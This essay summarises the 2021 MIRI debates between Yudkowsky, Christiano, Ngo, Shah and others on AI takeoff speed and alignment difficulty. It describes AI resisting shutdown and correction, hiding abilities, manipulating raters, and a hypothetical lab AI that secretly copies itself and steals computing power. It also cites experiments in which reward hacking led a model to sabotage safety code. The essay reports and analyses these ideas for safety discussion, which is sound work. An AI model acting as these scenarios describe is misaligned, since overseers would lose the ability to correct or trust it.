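# The Late 2021 MIRI Conversations: Yudkowsky's debates on AI takeoff and alignment difficulty

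## What were the conversations, and what was in dispute?

The Late 2021 MIRI Conversations are a series of chat logs and documents about the future of artificial intelligence (AI). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, published them between November 2021 and February 2022. In most of them Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues with researchers from other organisations. Yudkowsky expected AI to go suddenly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and thought the change would probably kill everyone. Paul Christiano expected gradual progress, with AI transforming the economy for some years before it reached its full power. Richard Ngo thought AI systems might help people solve the safety problem before the systems became dangerous.

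All the participants thought the danger was real. At the start of the first conversation, on 5 September 2021, Ngo agreed with Yudkowsky that humans would find it very difficult to control arbitrarily capable AIs. But he doubted that humans would have to face the problem in that form, because "at a certain point AIs will be doing most of the work".

Much practical planning depends on how suddenly AI advances, as the blogger Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. If the change is gradual, people will see it coming. They can test systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones and win governments' support, though no single actor will be in control. If it is sudden, most people will still think powerful AI is thirty years away when it arrives, and researchers will need to finish the safety theory beforehand, without trial and error.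 So someone who expects a slow change should put more effort into policy, while someone who expects a fast one should put more into getting the technical details right in advance.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and act across about as wide a range of domains as a human. Some definitions are stricter. In a report on takeoff speeds, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, used the term to mean AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

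The difference in meaning between the two words caused some trouble. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) includes an email in which Ngo pointed out that humans are general intelligences too, and that he did not think every AGI could destroy the world. He suggested describing the disagreement differently, with Yudkowsky talking about some level of general intelligence that leads to destruction and Ngo about what people could do with systems below it.

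Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. A misaligned system may be extremely capable but use its abilities for something its developers did not want.

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and "fast" and "slow" describe how abrupt the change is. Even Christiano's slow takeoff would be very fast by ordinary standards. According to Alexander, the world economy now doubles about every 25 years, and in that scenario it would double within four.

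Recursive self-improvement is AI improving AI, with each gain speeding the next. The mathematician Haggstrom (2013) described the extreme version, in which an AI better than humans at building AIs builds a smarter one, which builds an even smarter one, and within weeks or even hours the result can take over the world. Yudkowsky calls a very fast case "FOOM". Self-improvement is only one route to a fast takeoff. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky had long thought that extra computing power would also contribute.

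### The earlier debates

Yudkowsky had already debated takeoff speed in public with the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008, in a long series of posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. The 730-page *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects those posts, guest contributions by James Miller and Carl Shulman, a transcript of a live debate from 2011, and Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report, "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics".

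Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people's inventions build on one another over decades and no single moment marks its arrival. Yudkowsky expected the process to take between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting. Hanson also expected the first human-like AIs to be uploaded human brains. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain uploading, which Alexander thought made Hanson's position less relevant than it had been in 2008.

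Christiano then became the main defender of the gradual view. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano 2018), published on 24 February, argued that before anyone builds AGI, someone will build a slightly worse version that will already transform the world. MIRI's staff disagreed, but they posted only brief comments, explaining that they lacked the time for a proper answer, and published no long reply until the 2021 logs. On 14 September 2021, at Ngo's request, Yudkowsky typed his reactions into the chat as he went through the essay, and he and Christiano then debated it live.

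The two camps were closer in their probabilities than in their rhetoric. Christiano told Alexander that he still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

### AI in September 2021

ChatGPT was more than a year away. The best-known system was GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. It continued whatever text a user gave it, and with the right prompt could translate, answer questions or do simple reasoning. OpenAI had just released the first Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained further on computer code, which could write short programs from a description. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had built AlphaFold 2, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, and MuZero, which learned board games and Atari games without knowing the rules in advance.

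Yudkowsky was only partly impressed by these systems. In his comments of 14 September, he said that MuZero and GPT-3 had a "weirdly shallow kind of generality" and that neither was as smart or as deeply general as a chimpanzee. He said that AlphaFold 2, unlike the first AlphaFold, was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape, but that neither version had had much effect outside the laboratory.

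Yudkowsky and Ngo also discussed what GPT-3 implied for Yudkowsky's earlier debate with Hanson. Hanson had expected that AI would need separate training in many specific domains. Yudkowsky had replied that humans can design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex" in the way they have a visual cortex. On 5 September 2021 he told Ngo that reality had turned out more extreme than his own side of the debate, since GPT-3 had a simpler design and generalised more widely than he had argued it should. Ngo agreed that this was evidence against Hanson's view. But he also took GPT-3 as some evidence against Yudkowsky's, because it could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very "agentic", meaning that it didn't act much like something with its own goals.

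Ngo's reading seems at least as fair as Yudkowsky's. The 2008 debate was mainly about speed, and a system that generalises widely could still improve slowly. GPT-3's breadth does count against Hanson's picture of piecemeal training, but Yudkowsky says he had not foreseen that breadth either.

### Who took part, and how

Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger worked at MIRI. Christiano worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit he had founded. The sequence page *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists Rohin Shah at DeepMind, Carl Shulman at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, Ajeya Cotra at Open Philanthropy, and Ngo as "now at OpenAI". Cotra had written the "biological anchors" report, which forecasts AI development from estimates of the computing done by brains and evolution. The participants with smaller parts were Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder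 of Skype who funds AI safety work; Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy; and Beth Barnes, an alignment researcher.

The participants were a small circle. Most had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and most had worried about AI for years. AI researchers who thought this concern was misguided took no part, so the logs don't represent the full range of opinion in the field.

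Most of the exchanges were live chats on Discord, and Soares moderated those between Ngo and Yudkowsky. Ngo and Soares also wrote running summaries in shared Google documents, where others added comments. One instalment, *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, centres on a document in which Ngo set out his own position, because he had spent much of the debate until then questioning Yudkowsky's. The exchange with Shah began by email.

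*2021 MIRI Conversations* credits Bensinger as the editor and Matthew Graves with helping on the formatting. The preface to the first log describes the transcripts as a complete record of several channels. The editors fixed typos and a few confusing sentences, moved some messages so that replies followed what they answered, and removed nothing of substance except the names of people who preferred to stay anonymous. MIRI's *December 2021 Newsletter* (2021), sent while the conversations were still being released, called them "relatively unedited and raw".

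MIRI also published two pieces as background. One was a discussion from early September between Yudkowsky and anonymous participants. According to MIRI's index of the series, he thought that the situation looked "incredibly grim", that the field had made almost no progress on alignment, and that success would now need a "miracle", by which he meant a development that his model of the world did not predict. The other was a set of comments by Soares on a report about power-seeking AI by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The index divides the series itself into three parts, which include two written pieces as well as the chats.

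| Part | Dates | Main participants | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5–20 September 2021 | Ngo, Yudkowsky, Christiano, Soares, Tallinn | How hard is it to align an AI strong enough for a "pivotal act", one that stops anyone from later building an AGI that destroys the world? Will takeoff be fast or slow? |
| Two: chats | 20 September – 2 October 2021 | Christiano, Cotra, Shulman, Yudkowsky | Does AI progress follow smooth trends, and what do the two views predict? |
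| Two: fictional dialogue, "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines" | 19 October 2021 | Yudkowsky | Can estimates based on biology tell anyone when AGI will arrive? |
| Two: written reply | 23 December 2021 | Karnofsky | What was the biological anchors report meant to show? |
| Three | 25 September – 27 November 2021 | Ngo, Christiano, Shah, Yudkowsky | Could limited AI do the needed science? What will AI do in the near term? Why might alignment fail? |

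The order of publication only roughly matches the order of events. Yudkowsky's October dialogue appeared before chats from September, and some logs contain remarks added weeks later. The conversation of 5 September, for example, opens with two comments that Yudkowsky wrote on 6 November.

MIRI released the last logs on 28 February 2022 and announced a public question session for 2 March. Christiano, Ngo, Shah, Soares and Yudkowsky agreed to take questions. The announcement, *AI views and disagreements AMA*, said that they would all speak for themselves and not for their employers.

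In the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* comment thread on LessWrong, the website that hosted the session, participants disagreed about how to think about the future. The commenter Vaniver asked why Yudkowsky seemed to speak from one complete picture of the future, while others offered statements that were merely "not absurd". Christiano answered that he had a complete picture too, but a probabilistic one, spread over many possible worlds. He thought Yudkowsky was overselling a different way of thinking about the future, and that differences in communication style mattered even more. Soares defended the demand for a single worked-out story. He wrote that people who reason about properties of the future one at a time can lose track of which ones are incompatible, like someone who claims to imagine a number that is both odd and even. He proposed describing at least one hopeful world that has all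 the desired properties at once, which he said almost nobody visibly tried to do. Shah told Vaniver that he had given a fairly concrete answer to every request for concreteness.

Soares is right that contradictions are much easier to spot in a detailed story. But every added detail makes the story less likely to come true, and a reader can easily mistake a vivid story for a likely one.

### Why the logs are hard to summarise

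In the first session, Yudkowsky wanted to address the points where he guessed people like Ngo got stuck, while Ngo wanted to ask questions. When Ngo asked which kinds of AI Yudkowsky had in mind, Yudkowsky began by explaining that he might look for a step whose difficulty the other person had not noticed. Ngo replied that he had no particular procedure in mind and was just uncertain how hard the problem would be. When Yudkowsky reread the log in November, he admitted that he looked evasive in places. He thought he had answered most of the questions, though often later in the conversation, and said it would have gone better if both had stated their positions first.

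In his other note of 6 November, he asked anyone summarising the dialogue not to describe something as his "main" idea or "key" point. For example, they should write "Eliezer replied that" instead of "Eliezer's main reply is". He explained that he fits his arguments to the person he is talking to. Years ago he had to persuade people that superintelligence was possible at all, whereas the people he now argued with mostly accepted that and got stuck elsewhere. He had made a similar complaint on 14 September, after sketching how an AI might secretly improve itself. He said that people tend to treat any concrete example he gives as the linchpin of his worldview, and to think they have refuted the worldview once they find a flaw in the example.

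The request is reasonable, but it can leave readers unsure how much a successful objection to an argument would matter. Shah ran into this problem straight away. On 6 November he sent round a draft summary for his *Alignment Newsletter* that began with Yudkowsky's "main argument", and Yudkowsky objected the same day. Shah accepted the correction, then asked what role the argument played. It might be one of several independent reasons for pessimism, in which case refuting it would change almost nothing. It might be the central argument in a form adapted to Ngo, in which case a good refutation would change a lot. Or it might be something Yudkowsky rarely thought about that had happened to come up. If Yudkowsky could not say, Shah wrote, he would just call it "His argument in this particular dialogue".

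## Why did Yudkowsky think alignment was so hard, and what did Ngo and Shah reply?

The argument that Ngo and Yudkowsky went over on 5 and 8 September 2021 runs roughly as follows.

1. Once AGI exists and developers can scale it up to dangerous levels, there will be at best a period of three months to two years in which only a few actors have it.
2. In that period, someone has to carry out a pivotal act, so that nobody else's AGI destroys the world. Yudkowsky argued that this would take an AGI, because otherwise people could do it today, and he knew of no such act.
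3. To find a plan that powerful, an AI must search through a great many possible actions for those with the right results. Yudkowsky called this "consequentialism", which here has nothing to do with the ethical theory.
4. An AI that searches that well will, by default, also find ways around people who try to correct it or switch it off.
5. Developers have to get this right on the first try, because a failed attempt kills everyone.

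Yudkowsky thought that alignment would fail by default, and he kept correcting Ngo's summaries when they said that it "will" fail. He said that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could even build a superintelligence that believed 2 + 2 = 5, but he didn't expect them to find the right methods in time.

### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act was to build self-replicating nanomachines that work in the open air and use them to melt all GPUs, the chips that run most AI. He didn't propose doing this, because the machines would have to cope with the complexity of the outside world, which would make the AI that designed them needlessly hard to align. He said he had in mind another act for which the AI would be easier to align, but that it was also far outside what is politically acceptable. He used the GPU example to show roughly how powerful and how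 unacceptable a sufficient act would be, and because he could truthfully tell anyone who was outraged that he had no plans to do it.

On 8 September Ngo offered two milder candidates. AI could help monitor every AGI project well enough for the US and China to work together without either fearing that the other was secretly racing. Or it could produce evidence of the danger so compelling that world leaders would slow AI development. Yudkowsky replied that governments would never agree to monitoring strict enough to work, and that persuasion on that scale meant superhuman manipulation, which was about the worst thing to try to align.

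Ngo had also complained that the idea of a pivotal act "builds in doom by default". The idea assumes that ordinary politics can't buy much time, which Yudkowsky and Carl Shulman discussed in comments on the document that Ngo shared on 25 September. Shulman agreed with Yudkowsky that banning AI would be much harder than banning chemical weapons, which had little military value, but pointed out that the most advanced chips all came from a single supply chain, which relied on one maker of lithography machines, ASML. Yudkowsky said this had moved him somewhat. They agreed that if the world lost ASML and its suppliers, it could not rebuild them within two years but could within ten. Ten years is much longer than the window in Yudkowsky's argument, though he thought that maintaining control over chips might mean threatening former allies with missiles.

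Ngo moved too. He said in November that he had come about 15% of the way towards Yudkowsky's position, mostly because of the arguments about how hard coordination is.

### Why a strong search would resist correction

Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to do hard science would have most of what it needs to take over the world. In the same way, a system trained to drive red cars will also be able to drive blue cars, whether or not its developer wants that, because the two tasks have almost everything in common. Ngo replied that people who don't know how different abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who knew nothing about eyes, ears or the brain areas involved would assume that any thinking being could both see and hear.

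The car analogy illustrates Yudkowsky's claim but doesn't support it, because the abilities needed for science and world conquest might be as closely related as driving red cars and driving blue ones, or as separate as sight and hearing.

Yudkowsky also used the analogy of a broken time machine that has no mind and produces whatever output will lead to the most paperclips. If killing its builders leads to more paperclips, its output will kill them. He used this to argue that the danger comes from a strong search for results, whether or not the system doing the search has desires or a personality.

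On 12 September, Soares offered an analogy that Yudkowsky liked, comparing a plan to a laser aimed at a distant target. Someone aiming the laser has to refocus it in fog and redirect it around mirrors, and a plan that works in many different circumstances likewise needs ways of getting back on course. A human who shuts the AI down is like the fog, and a human who changes its goal is like a mirror. Developers want a plan that overcomes every obstacle except those two.

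The missing property, which he calls corrigibility, is an AI's willingness to be corrected or shut down, even after its developers have made a mistake in building it. This is awkward to achieve in an AI that scores every outcome and has an off switch. If it scores being switched off below continuing to run, it has a reason to guard the switch, and if it scores being switched off higher, it has a reason to get someone to press it. MIRI held workshops to look for a solution. Soares told Shah that some attempts produced an AI that would bet at unreasonable odds that nobody would shut it down. He said MIRI had hoped to show that the conflict was only superficial, but had failed.

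That is real evidence, but it concerns idealised agents that pursue consistent preferences. Shah doubted that AGI would have to be coherent enough for the problem to arise.

On 6 November, Shah and Yudkowsky also discussed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as a possible solution. In this design, the AI starts out unsure what humans want and treats their behaviour as evidence. Shah said such an AI would ask questions and be careful about irreversible actions. Yudkowsky replied that it would do so only while it still had something to learn. Later it would stop listening, which would be fine if it had learned the right goal, but corrigibility is meant for the case where it has learned the wrong one. Shah agreed that this design would not allow a shutdown, and realised he had been using "corrigibility" in a different sense.

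### The planner that only answers hypothetical questions

On 8 September, Ngo tried to separate reasoning about consequences from having goals. He imagined a planner that takes a description of a situation and a goal, then writes a plan. If someone gave it an imaginary situation, it would reason about consequences without trying to bring any about.

Yudkowsky granted that this idea was coherent and might be a bit safer. But he thought training might not produce a planner that cared only about hypothetical situations, and a plan that would harm its readers in an imaginary world might also harm real ones. Anyone could also make the planner dangerous by describing the real situation to it, without changing anything inside it. Soares guessed that some listeners would object that describing a plan is different from carrying it out. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that a single line of code would remove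 the difference.

Ngo asked whether training could produce a planner that spent 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that an AI that designed nanomachines and spent 1% of its time on how to kill its operators would be lethal. He also argued that asking for short, general plans wouldn't help, because the danger depends on how hard the AI has to think to find a plan that works. A program that printed "Hey Richard, go save the world!" would be easy to write and perfectly safe, because it would do no such thinking.

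Shah made more progress on this in November by asking whether Yudkowsky or Soares, if made much more intelligent, could write a plan to help an alien civilisation while leaving the aliens able to correct it. Soares said that he could but wouldn't want to. Shah replied that the problem then seemed to lie in the planner's motives. Soares said that the hard part was aiming a powerful optimiser. He would consider the problem mostly solved if someone already had one that only produced plans for reaching a given goal corrigibly.

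Soares's claim is more modest than the one Ngo had been arguing against. Yudkowsky had told Ngo that the danger lay in the structure of planning itself. On Soares's account, a well-motivated planner would be fine, so the question becomes what training does to an AI's motives.

### Ngo's case for getting help from AI first

Ngo thought that an AI's traits depend on its training. Humans evolved in harsh environments and in societies that rewarded the pursuit of power, and evolution hardly selected them for science. An AI trained mainly on mathematics and science would face much less pressure to seek power. It could be far better than humans at research and still be bad at pursuing goals in the world. For example, an AI that had practised on experiments lasting hours or days might lose track of what it was doing after a week.

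Yudkowsky doubted that limits like this would hold. As he remembered it, the language model Transformer-XL trained on passages of about 380 tokens (short pieces of text) and could then handle passages of about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by this tenfold increase, and Yudkowsky said that a hundredfold increase wouldn't surprise him.

Ngo hoped that such an AI could make a breakthrough in alignment before anyone built one able to take over. Yudkowsky considered this one of the worst jobs to give it. He argued that science is already more dangerous than proving theorems, because the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments, and humans have to judge the results. Alignment research would also need an AI that can write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. He would rather use a superintelligence to design nanomachines.

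Shah made the proposal more concrete on 6 November. He suggested that an AI assistant could label the parts of a neural network with concepts people understand, rewrite the network as readable code, or search for inputs that make another AI misbehave, so that developers could train on them. Yudkowsky had similar ideas on his list. He thought better tools of this kind would give people stronger evidence that their AI planned to kill them, but no way to make it stop planning that. Shah replied that training on the bad cases is an attempt to make it stop. They disagreed about how likely this was to work.

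Ngo also complained more generally that Yudkowsky had relied too heavily on one big abstraction in 2008, recursive self-improvement, and was now doing the same with consequentialism. At their next session, Yudkowsky denied that the old abstraction had been wrong. He said something more boring had happened first, when companies applied huge amounts of computing power to AI and it worked. He called this the "Law of Earlier Failure", meaning that predictions tend to fail at some dull early point before they reach the interesting one. Ngo answered that the argument from consequentialism needs an unstated premise that nothing else will come along and make it less relevant. Yudkowsky accepted this. He said it was reasonable to expect another surprise before AGI, but not to count on one that would save everyone.

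In a later chat with Ngo, Yudkowsky conceded that GPT-3's ability to memorise shallow patterns was some evidence for a view close to Christiano's. Ngo's complaint seems fair given that record, because if one sound argument about AI mattered less than its author expected, the next one deserves less confidence.

### Mathematics as a test

In the first session, Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's model ruled out AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky said it ruled out very little. An AI might prove a hard theorem by learning a vast number of shallow proof patterns and searching very deeply, without understanding mathematics as humans do. If a machine-readable proof could save the world, he would drop everything else and work on that, but he knew of no proof that would. In his comments of 25 September, he wrote that he was "pretty fine" with AI proving the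 Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before the world ends.

According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models on 20 November 2026.

In October, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems, after giving a model about 4,000 problems to try. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the results were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. 42% of them came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Yudkowsky had thought proofs of this kind were the least dangerous output. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said that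 a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of the results.

Ngo can claim to have predicted the order of events. He had written that he expected AI to become superhuman at proving theorems, and at programming and much of science, while it was still far from the kind of generality Yudkowsky feared. Yudkowsky can say that he never denied the part about theorems, and that the proofs haven't made anyone safer. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results, but expected some uses to follow once mathematicians understood the ideas.

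The comparison with red and blue cars is harder to judge. Ngo had imagined a mind that perhaps understood only mathematics, or mathematics and a few sciences. The models that found these proofs also write software and work as agents, so their mathematical skill did come with many other abilities. But their developers trained them on text of every kind and then deliberately taught them to act as agents. Their breadth therefore doesn't show that learning mathematics brings the other abilities with it. A system trained only on mathematics would be a better test.

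On 13 November 2021 Yudkowsky described a future in which people tinkered with descendants of GPT-4 but never got them to design interesting new things by writing out their reasoning. Shah thought that researchers would find a way to let models think for longer about harder problems, and that training on human reasoning in text could eventually reach the "deep patterns" Yudkowsky talked about. Shah's view has held up rather well, since models that reason at length in text now prove famous theorems. Yudkowsky was talking about engineering, and he made an exception for systems with a changed architecture, but he clearly expected less from this approach than it has achieved.

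None of this shows whether AI can do alignment research safely, because although Lean can check a proof, no program can yet check whether an AI has the goals its developers intended.

### Do goals carry over as well as abilities?

Shah's simplest proposal was to train an AI on human judgements in situations where it is too weak to do harm, such as replying to messages, and hope that it behaves well in dangerous ones. Yudkowsky expected the AI to remain capable in the dangerous situations but stop being corrigible. Shah thought either outcome was possible. He pointed out that Yudkowsky would never accept that a robot trained to drive only blue cars must be bad at driving red ones.

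Soares's reason for the difference was that every problem an AI meets in training rewards effective thinking, so training teaches it repeatedly. He said human values are not built into the problems in the same way and have no simple boundary. Shah replied that internet text is full of human values, and that training on human feedback aims at them fairly directly. He added that an AGI would already understand the relevant concepts, so training might only have to connect them to its behaviour.

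By 14 November Shah felt that the argument had become circular. He would ask why the AI would have a bad goal, and would hear what an AI with a bad goal would do. Yudkowsky came back to this on 21 February 2022, with two kinds of answer:

- Training selects for goals that happen to produce the right behaviour in the training environment. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and humans went on to build Moon rockets without caring much about that. Their abilities carried over to the new environment much better than their loyalty to evolution's "goal".
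- The feedback is wrong in systematic ways. Human raters have biases, and people can manipulate them. An AI that learned perfectly what produces high ratings would learn that fooling the raters, or seizing control of the rating system, produces them too.

So an AI is dangerous whether it learns its target badly or exactly. Shah had already suggested a method called debate as a way to address bad feedback. Two copies of an AI argue for different answers and a human picks the winner, so each copy has a reason to expose the other's tricks. Yudkowsky didn't believe this would work for the plans that mattered.

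Later experiments give some support to both sides. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user wanted insecure code for a security class, the effect disappeared. Training on one narrow habit changed the model's behavior broadly, and the change depended on what the habit implied about the assistant's intentions.

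*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2025) came closer to the situation that Shah and Yudkowsky had discussed. The researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project in 12% of trials. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chats, but it stayed misaligned when it worked as an agent.

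This is a small version of the failure Yudkowsky predicted, because the model's good behaviour didn't extend beyond the kind of situation in which it had learned it. But the researchers noticed the problem and found fixes. More varied safety training helped, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting cut the later misalignment by 75–90%. Yudkowsky had warned Shah that developers might remove the warning signs and leave the underlying problem in place, and an experiment on a model this weak can't rule out that these fixes did the same.

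Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case in September 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. They argue that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, so the systems end up with drives that matched the target only during training. One of their examples is that evolution gave humans a taste for sweet, energy-rich food, and humans then invented sucralose, a sweetener with no energy in it.

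The philosopher William MacAskill replied in a review that evolution is a poor comparison. Developers can watch an AI in a wide range of situations, including ones chosen to make it fail. They can also shape its behaviour in much finer detail and study its internals. These are large advantages, and the Anthropic team used some of them. But they help most while the AI is too weak to do much damage, and Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens once it is stronger.

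## Would AI transform the world gradually or all at once?

The advantages MacAskill listed matter most if AI is useful for years before it becomes dangerous. Christiano expected such a period, but Yudkowsky thought it might never come, or might pass without much effect on the economy.

In "Takeoff speeds", Christiano defined slow takeoff in measurable terms, as world output doubling over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year (1.19⁴ ≈ 2), compared with the 3–4% he quoted as normal. He thought AI capable of producing 50% growth would arrive years before AI capable of producing 100% growth.

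Other writers would not call this slow. The research group AI Impacts cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definitions, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

On 14 September 2021 Christiano said that before AI transformed the world, Google might spend hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, and chip production would expand so fast that it drove up the price of its inputs. He estimated existing spending at about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and expected it to reach trillions.

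Yudkowsky's "mainline view" was that economic growth would stay at about 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". The AI responsible would be a prototype that had not yet reached the market. Before that, there might be a strange period of perhaps three months or two years when "half-genius" systems existed, but nobody would let them build houses.

He also sketched how it could happen inside a laboratory. In his example, DeepMind uses an AI in a dozen experiments, where it helps to build smaller AIs, and then sets the next version to work on itself. That version gets better at rebuilding AIs and rebuilds itself again, and the excited staff give it ten times the computing power while they debate whether to alert Holden Karnofsky. The resulting AI is deeply general and realises it must hide its abilities from people. It secretly builds another version of itself elsewhere on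 the internet, which steals computing power and becomes superintelligent. Yudkowsky stressed that this was an illustration and not a forecast. He only needed one story he couldn't rule out in which a precursor had 95% of the final system's code without 95% of its effect.

### Why Christiano expected a worse system first

Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build, so if it is nearly as good and many people want it, somebody will build it first. If a company could raise some sum to train an AGI capable of taking over the world, he argued, somebody could almost certainly have profited six months earlier by raising half as much to train an AI that merely transformed the world. Yudkowsky objected that this assumes the owners can control what they build. He thought an AI able to transform the world quickly, despite bureaucratic resistance, would already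 be dangerous.

The same reasoning applies to AI research. At some point, Christiano said, people working with AI will make progress twice as fast as before. Suppose it takes 12 months to reach that point. The next doubling might take six months, because research now moves twice as fast, and the one after that three. However many doublings follow, the total (12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + …) never exceeds 24 months. In practice some limit, such as the supply of chips, would stop the process earlier.

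Even Christiano's takeoff is fast at the end. The first doubling takes half the total time, and every doubling after the third happens in the last three months. It counts as gradual because there is a long early period when people can see AI speeding up research and respond.

He also argued that the process should start with a doubling time of about a year. If human researchers double AI's output every year, AI will overtake them when it can do the same in about a year. He said it makes no sense for AI to contribute nothing until it can double its abilities in ten seconds. But he thought a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research and then one day changed their minds.

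Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI progress, and asked what would go on the vertical axis of the graph. On 21 September, Cotra helped him and Christiano state their disagreement more clearly. Both agreed that an AI able to go FOOM in two hours would come after one that needed two years, but they disagreed about whether it would come more than two years after. Christiano expected the time required to fall along a smooth curve, perhaps halving every year. Cotra suggested that Yudkowsky expected it to drop straight from infinity to something short, and Christiano thought this was probably the main disagreement.

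### Yudkowsky's case for thresholds

Yudkowsky thought that "Takeoff speeds" confused a system's technology with its effects, which can change sharply after a small technical improvement. He pointed out that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He also argued that an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would cooperate because it would expect people to catch it, while one that could hide everything would turn against them, even though the two might be almost identical inside.

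The Bitcoin example is an objection to the idea that precursors would contain 90% of the technology, but Christiano told Yudkowsky he had no strong view about that. He expected earlier systems to do practically the same thing less well, so if a prototype could go FOOM in a day, another could have done it in a month some years before. The hiding AI is a bigger problem for him, because its behaviour changes all at once even though its abilities improve smoothly.

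Yudkowsky also argued that feedback has thresholds, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms, and the multiplication factor is the size of each generation relative to the last. Over 10,000 generations, a reaction with a factor of 0.999 shrinks about 22,000-fold, while one with a factor of 1.001 grows about 22,000-fold. Yudkowsky thought AI might likewise go from mediocre to great at improving itself in only a month, or even an hour.

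Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that he found the comparison confusing because AI has no equivalent of neutron decay. Any AI that can keep improving itself is above the threshold in some sense, even if each step takes years. He thought it mattered more whether each discovery makes the next one come faster, because the AI is now smarter, or slower, because the easy discoveries have already been made.

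Human researchers weaken the comparison further. Even below the threshold, a reactor with a steady outside supply of neutrons multiplies them twofold at a factor of 0.5, tenfold at 0.9 and a hundredfold at 0.99. People are a steady outside supply of ideas, so AI that can't yet sustain its own progress should still speed up theirs. How much warning this gives depends on how fast the factor rises, which the analogy can't establish.

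### The disputed cases

Yudkowsky repeatedly argued from human evolution. He said chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans, but not 10% of their impact. Evolution selected early humans for things like chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, yet the same kind of brain could also build nuclear power plants. He concluded that a fairly small change in design can produce a huge range of abilities.

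Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it left easy improvements unmade. He argued that AI developers want useful systems and will make such improvements as soon as they can. Alexander compared the chimpanzees to a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales would leap once it set one up, but a company that cares about profit would already have one. Yudkowsky granted that progress should look somewhat different when people are aiming for generality. But he complained that Christiano had merely found a reason why the chimpanzee example might not apply, then gone back to assuming progress would be smooth.

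Christiano thought brain size explained most of the difference between chimpanzees and humans, which would make humans something like a scaled-up version of an existing model. Yudkowsky replied that elephants' brains weigh three to four times as much as ours, and that large dinosaurs could have supported extra brain tissue more easily than our ancestors could. If size were enough, these animals should have developed human-level intelligence first. Shulman suggested that intelligence is less useful to such animals. The claimed correlation between intelligence and job success is 0.6 or more for scientists and doctors but only about 0.2 for simple manual labour, and it is presumably lower still for a creature without hands.

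Cotra pointed out that Yudkowsky had argued that brain algorithms had improved since the dinosaurs, but not that there had been a major innovation since our common ancestor with chimpanzees. He agreed that his model didn't require the recent innovation in the same way. Human evolution is therefore considerably weaker evidence that AGI needs a new discovery. Scaling up an old design might still have sudden effects, as Yudkowsky later argued with the example of the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which flew when its predecessors hadn't, even though it needed no new kind of steel.

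The argument about AlphaGo relied more on numbers. DeepMind's program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, though Yudkowsky recalled that skilled forecasters had given it a 20% chance. He saw the win as a break from the trend, achieved with very little new technology. Christiano said that hardly anyone had invested in Go programs, so a large laboratory could easily leap past individual programmers. He estimated that programs had improved by about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year since 1980, and that the first AlphaGo was only four or five stones better than programs from four years earlier.

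Its successor was harder to explain. Christiano first estimated that it came about five years ahead of schedule, then recalculated. It stood about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. Normal progress was about 200 points a year, so this was 16 years' progress in roughly five. After allowing for extra hardware and inflated ratings, he settled on about ten years ahead, and agreed that this was much more than his first estimate.

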